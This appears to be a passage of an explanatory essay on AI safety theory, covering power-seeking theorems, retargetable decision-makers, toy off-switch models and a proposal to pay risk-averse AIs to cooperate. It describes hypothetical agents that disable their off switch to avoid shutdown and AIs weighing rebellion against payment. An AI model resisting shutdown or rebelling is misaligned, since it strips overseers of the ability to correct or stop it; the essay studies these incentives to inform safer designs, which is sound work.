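V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* under a reward function R, γ is the weight on later rewards, and the average covers a range of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, or 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in receives the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With nine such states, the average is 9/10.

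The theorems apply when the environment has a certain symmetry, where one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus more. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions then make it optimal to keep the larger set of options. Many environments where someone can shut down the agent have this symmetry. The proofs assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and acts optimally, which no real system does.

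Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The satisficer below picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

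| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Suppose each goal that makes the agent choose death can be rearranged into *n* goals that make it choose survival, and no rearranged goal appears twice. Then at least *n* times as many goals lead the agent to choose survival as death. For the Pac-Man maximizer, *n* is 2. The result covers agents that satisfice, agents that minimize utility, and agents that choose better options more often without always choosing the best.

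The result is about how many goals favour survival, not how hard an agent tries to survive. Averaged over the six assignments, the maximizer, the satisficer and an agent that picks an outcome at random all survive two times out of three. By symmetry, any rule that depends only on utilities picks each outcome equally often across all the assignments. With 500 outcomes that require survival and one that doesn't, all these agents would survive 99.8% of the time on average.

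The result covers quantilizers only if their baseline gives every option the same probability. Suppose the baseline is human behaviour, and people in the agent's position would resist being switched off one time in 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer would then resist at most 1% of the time, whatever its goal and however many options survival offers. A good baseline can therefore cancel the tendency, but satisficing alone does not.

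### What the theorems leave open

Turner and Tadepalli connect their result to selection by noting that developers want training methods they can retarget to many tasks. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it to a later one. Go-Explore, a newer algorithm, explores far more of the game and is therefore easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will tend to produce agents that seek power under most rewards.

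Whether an agent tends to preserve itself depends largely on whether its goal ranks outcomes or actions. Suppose four of the player's five possible first moves in *Montezuma's Revenge* lead to death. Under most goals that rank final outcomes, the best first move is the one that keeps the player alive. But if the agent ranks the moves themselves, the safe one comes first in only a fifth of the possible rankings. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect self-preservation from an agent that just follows a set of habits. Turner and Tadepalli accept that such agents are less worrying, but add that they are less useful.

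Developers also don't choose goals at random, so the share of goals that favour power is not the probability that a trained system will seek it. The power seeking in these theorems can be as modest as avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems don't establish that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires.

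Turner has criticized his early work too. He came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, and thinks the later paper is more likely to apply to real systems. Like Levine, he doubts that trained agents adopt their reward as a goal. The theorems are good evidence that giving up strict maximization does not by itself remove the incentive to keep options open, but weak evidence about how often real training produces agents that act on that incentive.

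### A cautious agent and its off switch

Caution can make an agent less safe, as a small example shows. An agent gets a reward of 10 if it stays on and nothing if its operators switch it off. It can give up 1 to disable the off switch and guarantee itself 9. An agent that maximizes expected reward disables the switch only if the chance of shutdown is above 10%. The table uses a best guess of 5% for that chance.

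| Rule | Leave the switch | Disable it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 9.5 | 9 | Leave |
| Multiplier preferences, θ = 20 | 9.4 | 9 | Leave |
| Multiplier preferences, θ = 5 | 8.6 | 9 | Disable |
| Maxmin, chance of shutdown between 0 and 30% | 7 | 9 | Disable |

The more the agent distrusts its estimate, the more attractive it finds a guaranteed 9 from disabling the switch. Operators can change this by making resistance risky. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch might fail, and failure always leads to shutdown. If the agent thinks the attempt could fail up to half the time, the worst-case expected payoff from trying is 4, the average of 9 and −1. The maxmin agent now leaves the switch alone.

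Caution has the opposite effect when the agent doubts its goal. Suppose the operators mistakenly switch off an agent with the right goal 15% of the time. An agent with the wrong goal does 20 units of damage if it keeps running, but the operators always notice and switch it off if they can.

| | Leave the switch | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal is right | 8.5 | 9 |
| Goal is wrong | 0 | −21 |
| Average, with a 1% chance that the goal is wrong | 8.4 | 8.7 |
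| Worst case, with a chance of up to 30% | 5.95 | 0 |

Here the expected-reward maximizer disables the switch and the maxmin agent leaves it alone. If the maxmin agent allows for both a mistaken shutdown and a wrong goal, the outcome depends on how likely it thinks each could be. For example, if it allows for up to a 30% chance of mistaken shutdown, it disables the switch when it allows for up to an 8% chance that its goal is wrong, but leaves the switch alone when it allows for up to 9%.

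Whether a robust agent is safe depends on what it is cautious about. Quantilizers guard against errors in their utility function, and Cohen and Hutter's agent guards against unprecedented events, so both have reasons to leave their off switch alone. An agent that guards only against interruptions has a reason to disable its off switch.

Doubt about the goal is also hard to guarantee. An agent that is certain of a wrong goal sees shutdown purely as a loss, so developers would have to instil the doubt during training. The doubt also has to last, because if the agent in the table learned enough to rule out any chance above 1%, it would disable the switch even under the maxmin rule.

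### Paying a risk-averse agent to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems cautious about resources such as money and computing power. The hope is that an AI with bad goals would then accept a small, reliable payment instead of gambling on a rebellion. Robust training objectives, by contrast, make agents cautious about their training reward.

Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion, which means an exponential utility function like the one behind multiplier preferences. For example, let the utility of *x* dollars be

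*u*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*/100)

An AI with this utility function prefers a sure $40, with a utility of 0.33, to an even chance of $100 or nothing, with an expected utility of 0.32. Even the whole universe has a utility of no more than 1 to it. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, the smallest payment that keeps it cooperative is as follows.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Payment if the AI is sure to get it | Payment if the AI sees a 98% chance of getting it |
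|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | $71 |
| 95% | $300 | $349 |
| 99% | $461 | No payment is enough |

A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of rebelling successfully would want more than half the universe in exchange for not trying. Forethought suggests that payments to a suitably risk-averse AI could be as low as 10 cents a day. The main condition is roughly that the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so the plan fails for AIs that are almost certain to win. One reader of the proposal worried that it would also remove the warning that failed rebellions give, because AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them.

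Critics add that some valuable tasks, such as coordinating a slowdown in AI development, may require an AI that cares about large amounts of resources. Developers also have to train risk aversion with small stakes and hope it carries over to stakes too dangerous to test. Risk aversion favours cooperation only while rebellion is the riskier choice. In the first off-switch example, multiplier preferences with θ = 5 led the agent to disable the switch, because disabling it required little sacrifice and was certain to work.
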